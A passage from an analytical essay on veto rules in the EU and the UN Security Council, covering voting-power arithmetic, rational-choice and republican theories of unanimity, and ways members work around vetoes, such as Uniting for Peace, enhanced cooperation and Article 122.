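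Critics doubted the reform was sufficient and found the timing suspicious. The day before the release, Hungary's parliament had created a Sovereignty Protection Office with powers to investigate organisations that received foreign money. In March 2024 the European Parliament took the Commission to court over the payment. Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that Hungary was "paid off" and that the EU rewarded obstruction instead of punishing it.

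### What the money and the elections changed

In May 2023, Wigler (2023) judged the conditionality regulation the most effective tool so far, despite important shortfalls, and called Article 7 a disappointing failure. By then, financial pressure had brought some reforms. Hungary had strengthened its judicial council and set up an Integrity Authority to look for corruption in the use of EU funds.

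Poland made concessions too, although the Council never used the regulation against it. The Commission withheld Poland's share of the recovery fund instead. In the summer of 2021, with billions of euros blocked, the Polish government announced that it would abolish a chamber that disciplined judges. Blätter, a German political monthly, links this decision to the money. The Court of Justice had also ordered Poland to suspend the chamber's work, and from October 2021 it fined Poland €1 million a day for not complying. Poland replaced the chamber in 2022, but the Commission did not think the reform went far enough to release the money.

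The two governments made the concessions they had to and kept most of their control over the courts. Hungary permanently lost about €1 billion at the end of 2024 because it had not met the remaining conditions in time, a loss Orbán was evidently willing to accept. The conditionality regulation also did not cover matters with no clear connection to the EU's budget, such as the ban on Pride marches.

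Elections brought larger changes. The Commission closed its case against Poland less than eight months after Law and Justice lost its majority. In February 2024 it had cleared the way for Poland to receive up to €137 billion, largely because of Tusk's plans for reform. In Hungary, lawmakers began within a few months of the election to change laws that had stayed in force through eight years of the Article 7 procedure.

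Fidesz's group in the European Parliament calls this a double standard. It argues that the EU punished only right-wing governments that criticised it and now cares more about having a compliant government in Hungary than about democracy there. The Polish decision gives the complaint some support, since the Commission released the money before Poland had passed its main reforms. But the Commission had better reason to trust the new Polish government, which wanted to restore independent courts, than its predecessor, which had spent eight years weakening them.

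The frozen funds may have helped Tusk and Magyar win power. Both promised voters that they would recover the money, and the freeze gave them a concrete example of what their opponents' disputes with the EU were costing. Its effect is hard to separate from other causes, such as inflation and corruption scandals. Orbán won easily in April 2022 even though the EU was already holding back Hungary's recovery grants.

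## When is the protection a veto gives worth the decisions it blocks?

A state with a veto can stop any decision it dislikes, but if other states have vetoes too, they can block decisions it wants. Whether the protection is worth this depends on how often each kind of decision comes up, how much harm an unwanted decision would do, and what happens if the body decides nothing.

### How vetoes add up

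Suppose each state with a veto accepts 95% of proposals and decides independently of the others. The chance that a proposal passes is then 95% raised to the power of the number of vetoes. This is about 90% with two vetoes, 77% with five, and 25% with 27.

Governments react to the same events and share interests with their allies, so a proposal that worries one government often worries several, and many proposals worry none. Suppose that all 27 governments accept four proposals out of five, and that each independently has a 75% chance of accepting any of the rest. Each government then accepts 95% of proposals overall, and about 80% pass. If each government accepted 95% of proposals independently of the others, only about 25% would pass.

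The EU's sanctions on Russia show that treating governments' votes as independent can badly underestimate the chance of agreement. If each of 27 governments independently accepted a renewal 95% of the time, the chance of six renewals in a row would be about one in 4,000. Governments renewed the sanctions list every six months for years, because most of them wanted the same thing.

Disagreement can also make matters worse than the simple arithmetic suggests. If twenty governments each object to a different 5% of proposals, nothing passes.

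The acceptance rate depends on the voting rule. Sponsors rewrite a text to satisfy a state that could block it, which raises the rate. But a veto also lowers the rate by giving governments a reason to reject proposals they don't object to, as Cyprus did with the sanctions on Belarus.

### Fifteen votes in the Security Council

Political scientists and economists measure voting power by asking how often a member's vote would change the result. Napel (2017), in *Voting Power*, shows that the Security Council's rule is equivalent to weighted voting, if one ignores abstentions. Each permanent member has seven votes, each elected member has one, and a proposal needs 39 to pass. The five permanent members and any four elected ones have exactly 39 votes, but if one permanent member is opposed, the other 14 members have only 38.

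A member's Shapley–Shubik index is based on every order in which the fifteen members could join a proposal's supporters one at a time. In each order, the pivotal member is the one whose support gives the proposal enough votes to pass. The index is the share of orders in which the member is pivotal.

An elected member is pivotal only if it arrives ninth, after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected members. There are 84 ways to choose those three. The eight members ahead of it can arrive in 8! orders (8 × 7 × ... × 1) and the six behind it in 6! orders. Its index is therefore (84 × 8! × 6!) / 15!, or about 0.19%. The ten elected members together have 1.86%, which leaves 98.14% for the permanent members, or about 19.6% each.

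Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good* expresses the same result as a ratio of about 105 to 1 between a permanent member's power and an elected member's. It also notes that enlarging the Council in 1965 reduced each elected member's power slightly, from 0.22%, because more elected members shared the power not held by the permanent five.

The figure of 105 to 1 depends on the choice of index. Under the Penrose–Banzhaf index, every combination of yes and no votes is equally likely and the order of arrival does not matter. For any one member, the other fourteen can vote in 16,384 ways. A permanent member's vote decides the result in 848 of them and an elected member's in 84, a ratio of about 10 to 1. The two indices differ because random ordering gives more weight to cases in which nearly everyone is in favour, where a permanent member can still block the proposal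 but an elected member's vote is usually not needed.

The same count shows how much the vetoes block. Fifteen members can vote yes or no in 32,768 combinations. A proposal passes in 848 of them, or 2.6%, because all five permanent members and at least four elected members must vote yes. Without the vetoes, any nine yes votes would be enough, and a proposal would pass in 9,949 combinations, or 30.4%.

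These percentages do not predict how many drafts the Council adopts. Hosli, Moody and colleagues (2011), in *Squaring the Circle?*, call the assumption that members vote independently implausibly strong. They note that members vote yes much more often than no, partly because states trade votes and put pressure on one another beforehand. They still find the assumption useful for comparing rules when nobody knows which questions will come up. They also repeated their calculations with correlated votes, using the permanent members' voting record in the General Assembly.

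With that caution, the combinations can show what each member gains and loses from the five vetoes.

| Member's position | Chance the proposal passes with five vetoes | Chance it passes with no vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent member in favour | 5.2% | 39.5% |
| Permanent member against | 0% | 21.2% |
| Elected member in favour | 2.8% | 39.5% |
| Elected member against | 2.3% | 21.2% |

If all five vetoes disappeared, 34 percentage points more of the decisions a permanent member wanted would pass, as would 21 points more of those it opposed. It should prefer to keep the vetoes only if an unwanted decision would hurt it at least 1.6 times as much as a wanted one would help. An elected member, which has no veto, should also want the permanent members to keep theirs if an unwanted decision would hurt it more than about 1.9 times as much as a wanted one would help, because those vetoes block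 some of the decisions it fears.

The ratio is probably far higher than either figure for a decision to use force against a nuclear power or its ally, and it is much lower for a decision to keep a humanitarian border crossing open. A single veto that covers both kinds of decision is bound to suit one of them badly.

### The cost of losing and the cost of deciding

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock developed the standard account of this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they describe a person who must choose a voting rule before knowing which questions will arise, and who weighs two expected costs. The external cost is the harm from decisions that others make against the person's wishes. It falls as the rule requires more votes, and reaches zero under unanimity. The decision cost is the time and effort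 spent reaching agreement, plus the value of agreements that are never reached. It rises as the rule requires more votes. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two.

Suppose nine states are choosing how many votes, *k*, a decision should require. Let the external cost be 90 − 10*k* and the decision cost be *k*².

| Votes required | External cost | Decision cost | Total | Total if external cost doubles | Total if both double |
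|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 1 | 81 | 161 | 162 |
| 3 | 60 | 9 | 69 | 129 | 138 |
| 5 | 40 | 25 | 65 | 105 | 130 |
| 7 | 20 | 49 | 69 | 89 | 138 |
| 9 | 0 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 162 |

The combined harm of losing votes and burden of deciding is lowest when a decision requires five votes, a simple majority. If losing a vote becomes twice as harmful, unanimity becomes the best rule. If the burden of deciding also doubles, a simple majority is best again.

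This weakens a common defence of unanimity, that some subjects are too important for majority voting. A bad decision about war or taxation could do great harm, but so could failing to decide. Importance favours unanimity only if it raises the external cost of bad decisions by more than the decision cost of failing to agree. In the example, if the decision cost stays the same, the external cost must rise by a factor of more than 1.7 for unanimity to be the best rule. At exactly 1.7, requiring eight votes is as good as requiring nine. *The Ambiguity of Determining the Optimal Majority* (2026) discusses cases in which unanimity is best and cases in which several rules tie.

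Members can also let each state decide a subject separately. If doing so costs 70 in the original example, a joint decision is worthwhile under any rule that requires three to seven votes, but not under unanimity. If it costs 60, a joint decision is not worthwhile under any voting rule.

Buchanan and Tullock thought the decision cost would rise steeply near unanimity. Under majority rule, a state that demands too much for its vote loses its influence, because the sponsors can turn to someone else. Under unanimity the sponsors need every vote, so each voter can try to obtain the whole benefit of the agreement, and the most stubborn do best. In a large group, they wrote, the cost of bargaining "might approach infinity". In the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they add that a rational person would always choose unanimity if reaching decisions cost almost nothing.

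The EU's record looks more like stubborn bargaining than the prediction that agreement would be almost impossible. Hungary, Greece and Slovakia used vetoes to extract concessions, but the other governments usually reached an agreement within months. EU governments deal with one another constantly, and one that asks for too much on one issue will need the others' help on another.

The model is difficult to apply to the Security Council because it assumes that people choose the rules without knowing who will benefit. At San Francisco, the great powers knew who would have the veto. Buchanan and Tullock acknowledged that a dominant group would have no economic reason to accept equal rules, so their argument can support giving everyone a veto but not giving one to only five named states.

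In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) tested whether people choose rules as the model predicts. They put 85 participants into groups of five. In each of nine rounds, a group chose how many votes a decision would need, from one to five, and then had to agree on a point on a grid. Each participant had a preferred point and lost money in proportion to its distance from the group's point. The group also paid between $0.50 and $2 for each vote that its proposer collected.

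As predicted, participants wanted stricter rules when a bad result cost a lot and votes cost little. On average, they wanted to require 3.7 votes in that round, against 2.2 when the costs were reversed. No group chose unanimity, and groups with less strict rules earned more.

The experiment is better evidence for the predicted direction of change than for a general case against unanimity. Its designers charged for each vote, so stricter rules were bound to be more expensive. A group that failed to agree also earned nothing that round, which made deadlock the worst possible result for everyone. A state satisfied with the status quo has much less to fear from deadlock.

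### Distance and the default outcome

Two veto holders who want very different things can block more decisions than twenty who want similar things. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this point in *Veto Players* (2002). He defines a "veto player" as any person or group whose agreement is needed to change existing policy, such as a president, a chamber of parliament or a party in a coalition.

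Suppose sanctions are measured on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (a complete embargo), and three governments with vetoes prefer 2, 5 and 8. If sanctions are at 4, the government that prefers 2 blocks any increase and the other two block any reduction. For the same reason, no policy between 2 and 8 can change. Giving a veto to a fourth government that prefers 6 would make no difference, because 6 is already between 2 and 8. If the fourth government prefers 10, no policy between 2 and 10 can change.

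Who holds a veto can matter more than how many members have one. The EU has imposed more than twenty packages of sanctions on Russia, even though each of its 27 governments has a veto. The Security Council has imposed no sanctions on Russia because Russia is one of its five members with a veto.

The result also depends on where the governments start. If there are no sanctions, the government that prefers 2 will accept anything up to 4, as Russia would in the example based on Voeten's argument. If a complete embargo is already in force, the government that prefers 8 will accept a reduction to 6 but no lower. The same three governments, each with a veto, therefore end up at 4 or below in the first case and at 6 or above in the second. A veto protects a state only to the extent that the state can tolerate the default outcome. For example, Russia's veto could not extend the peacekeeping mission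 in Western Sahara when its mandate was about to expire.

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf examined one kind of default in *The Joint-Decision Trap* (1988), which compares German federalism with the European Community, the EU's predecessor. If governments fail to agree on a new common policy, each remains free to act alone, as France did when it introduced its own digital tax in 2019 after the EU's plan failed. But once a common policy exists, it binds every government until they agree to change it, including those that would no longer choose it.

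Scharpf's main European example was farm policy. The Community bought surplus food at guaranteed prices, and its governments usually sought unanimity even where the treaty allowed a majority to decide. Governments whose farmers gained could resist cuts, and the others could not withdraw from the policy alone. Scharpf argued that such systems produce worse policies than their members could reach and also keep members from changing the system, since states that benefit from a rule can vote to preserve it.

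He did not think this was inevitable. Governments get stuck when each bargains only for its own advantage, but they can escape if they first look for solutions that benefit them all and then settle how to divide the gains. The trap is not permanent, since the treaties of the following two decades moved many subjects to qualified majority voting, although every change needed unanimous agreement.

An expiry date prevents an outdated decision from lasting forever, but it exposes useful decisions to repeated vetoes. In the simple model with five vetoes and a 95% acceptance rate, a proposal has a 77% chance of passing once and only an 8% chance of surviving ten annual renewals. But a doubtful government may agree to a one-year mission when it would have vetoed one it could never end. The case for an expiry date is therefore strongest when members might otherwise not act at all, and weakest when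 people come to depend on what the body has started.

### When members must judge the facts

Members sometimes share an aim but disagree about the evidence, for example about whether a country is hiding a weapons programme. Using the example of a jury, Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer showed in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that requiring unanimity for a finding of guilt can make convicting an innocent person more likely, not less, when people vote strategically.

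Suppose nine jurors each receive a private clue that is correct 70% of the time. The defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the jurors consider a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad.

Under unanimity, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if the other eight all vote to convict. If those eight are voting according to their clues, all eight clues point to guilt. A juror whose own clue points to innocence should still put the odds of guilt at about 377 to 1 and vote to convict. But if everyone reasons this way, votes to convict no longer reveal much about the clues. In the model's equilibrium, where no juror can do better by voting differently, jurors whose clues point to innocence vote to convict about 77% of the time.

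| Rule and behaviour | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Five votes of nine, jurors follow their clues | 10% | 10% |
| Unanimity, jurors follow their clues | 0.002% | 96% |
| Unanimity, jurors vote strategically | 20% | 48% |

If jurors each vote according to their own evidence, a unanimity rule almost never convicts an innocent defendant, but it acquits nearly everyone who is guilty. When jurors vote strategically, unanimity convicts the innocent and acquits the guilty more often than majority rule does.

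*A Bayesian Model of Voting in Juries* (Duggan and Martinelli, 1998) finds that the problem with unanimity persists when evidence can vary continuously in strength instead of being limited to two possible clues. As the jury grows, the chance of a mistake falls towards zero under every rule that requires a fixed share of the votes, except unanimity.

The most important objection is that these jurors never talk. Duggan and Martinelli acknowledge that in the two-clue model, a single straw vote would let jurors with the same aims share their clues, so none would need to guess from the others' votes. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, defends unanimity by taking communication and possible mistrials into account. Feddersen was less optimistic, telling Chen (2002) in *Judging the Jury Vote* that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought.

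Laboratory evidence supports the prediction about how individuals vote but not the one about verdicts. In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) gave participants private clues and put them into juries of three or six. Under unanimity, many voted to convict even though their own clue pointed to innocence. Yet these juries convicted fewer innocent defendants than juries using majority rule. The researchers could explain both results by assuming that participants sometimes make mistakes. Under unanimity, a single mistaken vote to acquit prevents a conviction.

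Diplomats usually talk for weeks before they vote, so the problem may be smaller for them than for jurors who vote without talking. But governments also have conflicting interests, which gives them reasons to mislead one another in those talks.

A different voting rule can reduce the problem without removing the veto. In *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2018) recommend a majority rule with a separate veto. Members can vote yes, vote no or cast a veto, and a proposal passes if it has a majority and no vetoes. A member with weak doubts can then vote no without stopping the decision, so its vote still carries information. The researchers prove that this rule is at least as good for every member as the usual unanimity rules, and better for some. The EU similarly lets governments abstain without blocking a decision, and World Economic Forum (2015) reports that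 experiments by the same team strongly favoured unanimity with this option over unanimity without it.

### Decisions that nobody can enforce

Buchanan and Tullock's model and the jury model both assume that the losing side accepts the result, but international bodies often cannot rely on that. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, by the economists Giovanni Maggi and Massimo Morelli, focuses on this difference.

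In the main model, a group of states votes on a series of joint actions, each of which works only if everyone takes part. A state that opposes an action can refuse to carry it out, but cooperation then ends for good. An outvoted state therefore compares what it would lose by complying now with what it expects to gain from future decisions.

In the nine-state example, suppose each state independently supports four proposals out of five. A successful action gives each supporter a gain of 5 and each opponent a loss of 6, so the total benefit is positive whenever at least five states are in favour. Under a majority rule of five votes, each state gains an average of 2.8 per proposal. Under unanimity the average is 0.7, because one opponent can block an action and most proposals have at least one opponent.

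Majority rule is therefore four times as valuable if states comply. An outvoted state loses 6 by complying. If it values each future decision half as much as the one before, all its future gains from cooperation are worth only 2.8 today, so it will refuse. It complies only if it values each future decision at least 68% as much as the one before. Below that level, majority rule breaks down and unanimity is the best rule the states can sustain, because it never requires a state to act against its own interests.

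In the model, the best rule is either the efficient majority or full unanimity. A threshold between them, such as seven votes instead of five, would leave fewer states outvoted, but each outvoted state would still lose 6 by complying, and the arrangement would be worth less to it.

Majority rule should suit governments that expect to remain in office and bodies that make decisions often, since both conditions make future cooperation more valuable. It should also suit members with similar preferences. In a range of intermediate cases, the best arrangement should be unanimity on high-stakes questions and majority voting on technical ones, similar to how the EU divides subjects. The majority can sometimes pay outvoted states to comply, but this gives supporters an incentive to pretend to object.

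The EU's 2015 asylum scheme fits the argument. Hungary was outvoted and accepted no asylum seekers, even though the EU has a court and can impose fines. But many decisions do not need every member's participation. Hungary could not undermine the conditionality regulation by refusing to cooperate, because the EU withheld the money. The model does not justify a veto over such decisions.

Maggi and Morelli also predict that organisations will move from unanimity to majority rule and never back. The EU's treaties have generally followed that course, but practice moved back towards unanimity in 1966, when France won an understanding that governments would keep negotiating where a state's very important interests were at stake.

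In their conclusion they briefly consider members of unequal strength. A powerful state loses less if an organisation breaks up, so the others have less to threaten it with. They suggest, without proving it, that the best rule may then give a veto only to the powerful members. The sponsors of the UN Charter argued something similar in 1945. Both arguments support a veto over enforcement much better than one over choosing a Secretary-General or admitting a small country.

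### Domination by a majority and by a veto holder

All these models compare gains and losses, while the republican tradition in political philosophy starts from a concern with domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that domination makes a person unfree even if no one ever interferes with them. A slave with a kind master may do as he pleases every day, but only because the master allows it.

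Richard Bellamy applies this idea to the EU in *A Republican Europe of States* (2019). He treats the EU as an association of self-governing peoples, none of whom should dominate another. If a majority of governments could set Malta's taxes or send its soldiers to war, Malta would depend on their goodwill even if they never did either. A veto removes that dependence. This argument does not depend on how often majorities make harmful decisions.

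But a veto gives its holder power over others too. Buchanan and Tullock remarked that each voter has a monopoly over its own consent, so if a state needs a decision and cannot get it elsewhere, a veto holder can set conditions. North Macedonia experienced this with three EU members in turn, and an ally that relies on a permanent member's veto is in a similar position.

In *Political Constitutionalism* (2007), Bellamy defended majority voting within states because it gives citizens equal influence, and warned that special protections for minorities can preserve the advantages of people who are already powerful. This objection is weaker against a rule that gives every member a veto, since each government can then withhold its consent. It applies fully when only some members have a veto, or when the people affected have no vote.

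The veto also protects governments, whose interests may differ from those of their citizens. Hungary and Poland, for example, promised to block Article 7 sanctions against each other. This protected both governments from outside interference, but it also deprived Hungarian and Polish judges of possible help against interference from their own governments.

Whether a veto reduces domination depends mainly on what happens if no decision is made. Vetoing a proposal to impose a tax on Malta leaves Malta's parliament in charge, and the other states can still adopt the tax at home. But when a veto blocks aid convoys into Syria, people there remain dependent on a government that can refuse them food.

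Abolishing a veto does not by itself free anyone from domination, because the majority may then be able to act at will. Pettit wanted citizens to be able to contest decisions before courts and other independent bodies, and did not propose giving each of them a veto, which would make government unworkable. States can have similar protection in an organisation whose court has real authority. In the conditionality regulation case, the Court of Justice held the EU to the narrower purpose of protecting its budget. A state sanctioned by the Security Council has no comparable court to turn to, so a state that gave up its veto there would have much less protection to replace it.

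## How do members act when a veto blocks them?

A veto stops one body from taking one decision under one rule. Members that still want the result can take the question to another body, use a different rule, or act without the state that objected. They can also try to make vetoes more damaging to the states that cast them, or write an agreement so that deadlock produces the result they want.

### Moving the decision to the General Assembly

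UN members can use a procedure called Uniting for Peace to move a blocked question from the Security Council to the General Assembly, where every state has one vote and none has a veto. The Assembly adopted the procedure in November 1950 to get around the Council's deadlock over the Korean War. If disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting to maintain peace, the Assembly can recommend collective measures, including armed force after a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

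The Assembly can meet in an emergency special session within 24 hours. Any nine Council members can call one, because the vote is procedural, and so can a majority of UN members. The Assembly then needs a two-thirds majority to make recommendations. According to Security Council Report, the Council has used the procedure eight times and the Assembly five.

The Uniting for Peace procedure had its clearest success in the Suez crisis. On 31 October 1956, a day after Britain and France vetoed two drafts, the Security Council voted seven to two to call an emergency session of the General Assembly. Britain and France voted against but could not block it. Within a week the Assembly had demanded a ceasefire and created the UN Emergency Force to supervise it. American financial pressure did more to make Britain withdraw, but the force allowed the British and French to hand their positions over to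 UN troops.

The General Assembly could not make Egypt accept the UN troops, who stayed only as long as Egypt consented. Egypt withdrew its consent in May 1967 and was at war with Israel less than three weeks later. The Security Council had also sent the question of Hungary to the Assembly in 1956, but the Soviet Union ignored the Assembly's calls to withdraw its forces.

The Assembly decides the UN's budget and can set up its own bodies, but it can only make recommendations to states about peace and security. In its 1962 *Certain Expenses* opinion, the International Court of Justice found that the Assembly could organise a peacekeeping operation with the consent of the states concerned, but only the Council could order coercive action. The Court also found that the cost of the Suez force was a normal UN expense that all members had to share, but the Soviet Union still refused to pay.

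The Assembly has used the procedure to recommend force only once, in February 1951, when it called on states to assist the UN action in Korea. Scholars disagree about whether this call authorised anything new or endorsed what the Council had already decided.

After Russia vetoed a draft resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Security Council used Uniting for Peace for the first time since 1982. The General Assembly deplored the invasion by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions, but Russia continued the war. That November the Assembly recommended a register of war damage, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, set one up the following May. In December 2024 the Assembly demanded a permanent ceasefire in Gaza, but the fighting went on.

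The Uniting for Peace procedure has become less necessary. Security Council Report cites the lawyer Larry Johnson, who points out that states designed it for an Assembly that did not sit all year and could not make recommendations on a conflict while the Council was dealing with it. The Assembly now meets throughout the year and often takes up the same conflicts as the Council. In December 2016 it created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria without invoking the procedure. Members can therefore use the Assembly to get a condemnation, an investigation or an operation that the host state accepts, but not to impose sanctions.

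### Making a veto more costly

In April 2022 the UN General Assembly adopted a rule requiring it to debate the situation concerned within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already discussing that situation in an emergency special session. The rule leaves the veto intact but makes the state that cast it face the other members. A group led by Liechtenstein proposed the rule, which Just Security's *The U.N. General Assembly’s Veto Initiative Turns One* traces to frustration over vetoes that blocked action on atrocities.

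A permanent member that has cast a veto may speak first in the debate. It does not have to explain its veto, but through the end of 2025 every vetoing member chose to speak. The United States, Britain and France co-sponsored the rule. Britain and France gave up little by doing so, since neither had cast a veto since 1989.

If the prospect of a debate discouraged vetoes, their number should have fallen. The table compares vetoes in the four years and seven months before the rule with those in an equal period after it. It uses the veto list from The Procedure of the UN Security Council, plus the three drafts that permanent members are known to have vetoed in 2026.

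| Subject of the blocked proposal | September 2017 to April 2022 | April 2022 to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Israel and the Palestinians | 2 | 10 |
| Everything else | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 15 | 23 |

Vetoes over the war in Gaza account for the whole increase in vetoes. On other subjects the permanent members blocked exactly as many proposals as before, so there is no sign that the rule discouraged them. Relations between the permanent members deteriorated badly after the invasion of Ukraine, so the rule may still have prevented a few vetoes. It could also have added some, because a veto now guarantees a public debate, which gives sponsors an extra reason to force a vote they expect to lose.

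The Syrian case shows how hard it is to tell whether General Assembly debates on vetoes affect how members act. On 8 July 2022 Russia vetoed a one-year renewal of the UN's aid route into Syria, and four days later it allowed a six-month renewal. Denmark later suggested that unity among the Security Council's ten elected members had helped. The Assembly did not hold its debate until 21 July, so at most Russia was reacting to the prospect of one. The debate after Russia's July 2023 veto did not revive the authorisation.

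States have sought restraint in advance through two voluntary codes. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the permanent members agree not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocities, and 107 states have supported the proposal. The same year a group of smaller states launched a code of conduct for every state that might serve on the Council. Its signatories promise not to vote against a "credible" draft resolution to prevent or stop genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. Britain insisted on the word "credible", perhaps because it feared politically motivated drafts. According to Security Council Report, 130 UN members have signed the code.

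Among the permanent members, only France backs the first code, and only France and Britain have signed the second. China, Russia and the United States, which have cast every veto since 1990, have signed neither. The codes have therefore never had a real test, in which a signatory wants to veto a draft but holds back because of its promise. An earlier attempt to have the Assembly endorse similar restraint failed in 2012. The permanent members opposed it, the UN's chief lawyer advised that it would need a two-thirds majority, and its sponsors withdrew it.

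Some lawyers argue that no new promise is necessary, because a veto that protects people committing genocide already violates international law. Jennifer Trahan has suggested that the Assembly ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion on this. Sceptics reply that when world leaders accepted a responsibility to protect populations in 2005, they worded the text to avoid giving the Council a legal duty to act. An opinion in Trahan's favour would not bind the permanent members, but governments could then argue that such a veto was unlawful as well as shameful.

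### Excluding the interested party

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council votes on settling it peacefully. Members observed this duty eight times between 1946 and 1951, with India abstaining four times, Britain three times and Egypt once. The legal scholar Enrico Milano found sixteen cases from 1952 to 1990 in which members ignored it. Argentina was one of the last members to cite the rule as a reason for not voting, in June 1960, when the Council discussed Israel's abduction of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Buenos Aires.

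On 30 September 2022, Russia vetoed a draft Security Council resolution condemning its referendums in occupied parts of Ukraine. The draft won ten votes, one more than it needed, so it would have passed if Russia had abstained. After an earlier veto that year, Norway told the Council that Russia should have abstained as a party to the dispute. In the Pact for the Future, adopted in September 2024, UN members called for full adherence to the Charter, including Article 27(3), which requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some Council votes.

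Reviving the duty to abstain would require settling some old questions. The Charter does not define a "dispute" or a "party" to one, and it is unclear who should decide contested cases. The duty also does not cover decisions on sanctions or force, and many resolutions do not state which chapter of the Charter they fall under. Sponsors could make this clear by citing the chapter on peaceful settlement in their drafts. To settle the other questions, the Assembly could adopt its own definitions or ask the Court for an opinion. The other permanent members have a reason not to invoke the duty against Russia, since it could one day keep them from voting too.

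Even a strict version of the duty would have let the Council condemn Russia's referendums but not order Russia to leave Ukraine. It would not have prevented American vetoes on Gaza unless a state that arms and supports one side counted as a party.

The members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) normally decide by consensus. In January 1992, when the organisation was still called a conference, they agreed that they could act without the consent of a state responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations of its commitments. This rule, known as consensus minus one, allowed only political measures that applied outside that state's territory.

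They used the rule that July to suspend Yugoslavia, by then reduced to Serbia and Montenegro, over its part in the war in Bosnia. The suspension did not stop the war, and it lasted until November 2000, after the fall of Yugoslavia's leader, Slobodan Milošević. The organisation had sent observers to Kosovo and two other regions, and although it could now exclude Yugoslavia from votes, it still needed Yugoslavia's agreement to keep them there. In 1993 Yugoslavia retaliated by refusing to extend the observers' stay while it remained suspended, and they left.

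Members have not suspended anyone under the rule since. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they could have ignored Russia's objection. But the rule lets them ignore only one state's objection, and Belarus, which had let Russian troops attack from its territory, could have objected too.

### Going ahead without the objector

Article 31 of the EU Treaty allows governments a stronger form of abstention on foreign policy, known as constructive abstention. A government that makes a formal declaration when it abstains need not apply the decision, but it must accept that the decision commits the EU and must not obstruct it. The decision fails if the governments making such declarations represent at least a third of the member states and at least a third of the EU's population.

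Hungary used constructive abstention in October 2022, when the EU created a mission to train Ukrainian soldiers. It took no part, and by early 2025 the mission had trained more than 70,000. Constructive abstention exempts a government from a decision it might otherwise veto, so it suits governments that object to taking part themselves. It does not help when a government wants to stop the others from acting or to win concessions in return for its consent.

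Enhanced cooperation lets at least nine member states adopt a measure among themselves, using the EU's institutions, if the Council finds that the EU as a whole cannot agree within a reasonable time. Outside foreign policy, the Council authorises this by qualified majority with the European Parliament's consent, so a single objector cannot block it. Only participating states vote on the measure, and it binds only them. Other member states can join later.

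The EU created its single patent by letting willing members go ahead without the others. Governments had tried for decades to create one patent valid across the EU, and Spain and Italy objected to a plan that gave English, French and German a special status. In March 2011 the Council authorised the other 25 states to go ahead under a procedure called enhanced cooperation. Spain and Italy argued in court that this evaded the unanimity rule. The Court of Justice disagreed in 2013, finding that the treaties allow enhanced cooperation on subjects that require unanimity. Italy joined in 2015, but Spain has stayed out. The first patents took effect in June 2023.

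Enhanced cooperation works well for a patent because the participants gain from it even if some countries stay outside. It is harder to use for a tax on business that can move abroad. In January 2013 the Council authorised eleven states to create a common tax on financial transactions, but the tax still required unanimity among those eleven. They also worried that trading would move elsewhere, and they never agreed on the tax. Enhanced cooperation offers little help in foreign policy, because all 27 governments must authorise it. The €90 billion loan to Ukraine used enhanced cooperation, but Hungary could still veto the related budget change.

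### Article 122 and the Russian assets

The EU's most disputed move to avoid a unanimity requirement involved roughly €210 billion belonging to Russia's central bank. The EU froze this money in 2022 under sanctions that all 27 governments had to renew every six months. Most of it is held at Euroclear, a securities depository in Belgium. A single veto could have released the money and deprived the EU of its main source of leverage over any peace settlement.

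On 12 December 2025 the Council adopted a separate ban on returning the assets to Russia, with Hungary and Slovakia voting against. It used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Council take measures "appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority. Because it chose this legal basis, the EU did not have to amend its treaties or use a passerelle clause, a provision for moving a subject from unanimity to majority voting. The new ban also does not have to be renewed every six months, so a government that wants to release the money must win a majority for it.

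Hungary's government called the decision unlawful, and some lawyers doubted its legality too. The treaty has a specific procedure for financial sanctions on foreign countries, which begins with a unanimous foreign-policy decision. Article 122 applies "without prejudice" to other procedures, and critics read this phrase to mean that the Council cannot use the article in place of them. They also pointed out that the assets had been frozen for almost four years. The risk that Hungary would veto a renewal was new, but they argued that this was not an economic emergency. Article 122 also gives the European Parliament no vote.

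Supporters answered that returning such a sum to Russia would prolong the war and seriously damage Europe's economy, so preventing it was an economic measure even if it also served foreign policy. The Council had used Article 122 in 2022 to cut gas consumption after Russia reduced supplies. The Court had also upheld the EU's power to withhold money from members over breaches of the rule of law, accepting that a majority decision with a narrow purpose can overlap with a procedure that requires unanimity.

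The argument depends on how closely the measure fits that economic purpose. It is plausible for a sum large enough to affect the course of the war. But if it also covered any foreign-policy decision with economic consequences, governments could outvote one another on almost every sanction, and the unanimity rule would protect very little. Belgium, Bulgaria, Italy and Malta voted for the ban but stated on record that it did not settle how the EU might use the money.

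That reservation mattered a week later, when EU leaders failed to agree on lending the frozen money to Ukraine, mainly because Belgium feared it would have to repay Russia if a court ruled against the plan. The Council had kept the money frozen by majority vote and might have been able to outvote Belgium as well. But the other members did not try to force the risk on the country that held most of the assets, and they borrowed the €90 billion instead.

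### Reversing the default at the WTO

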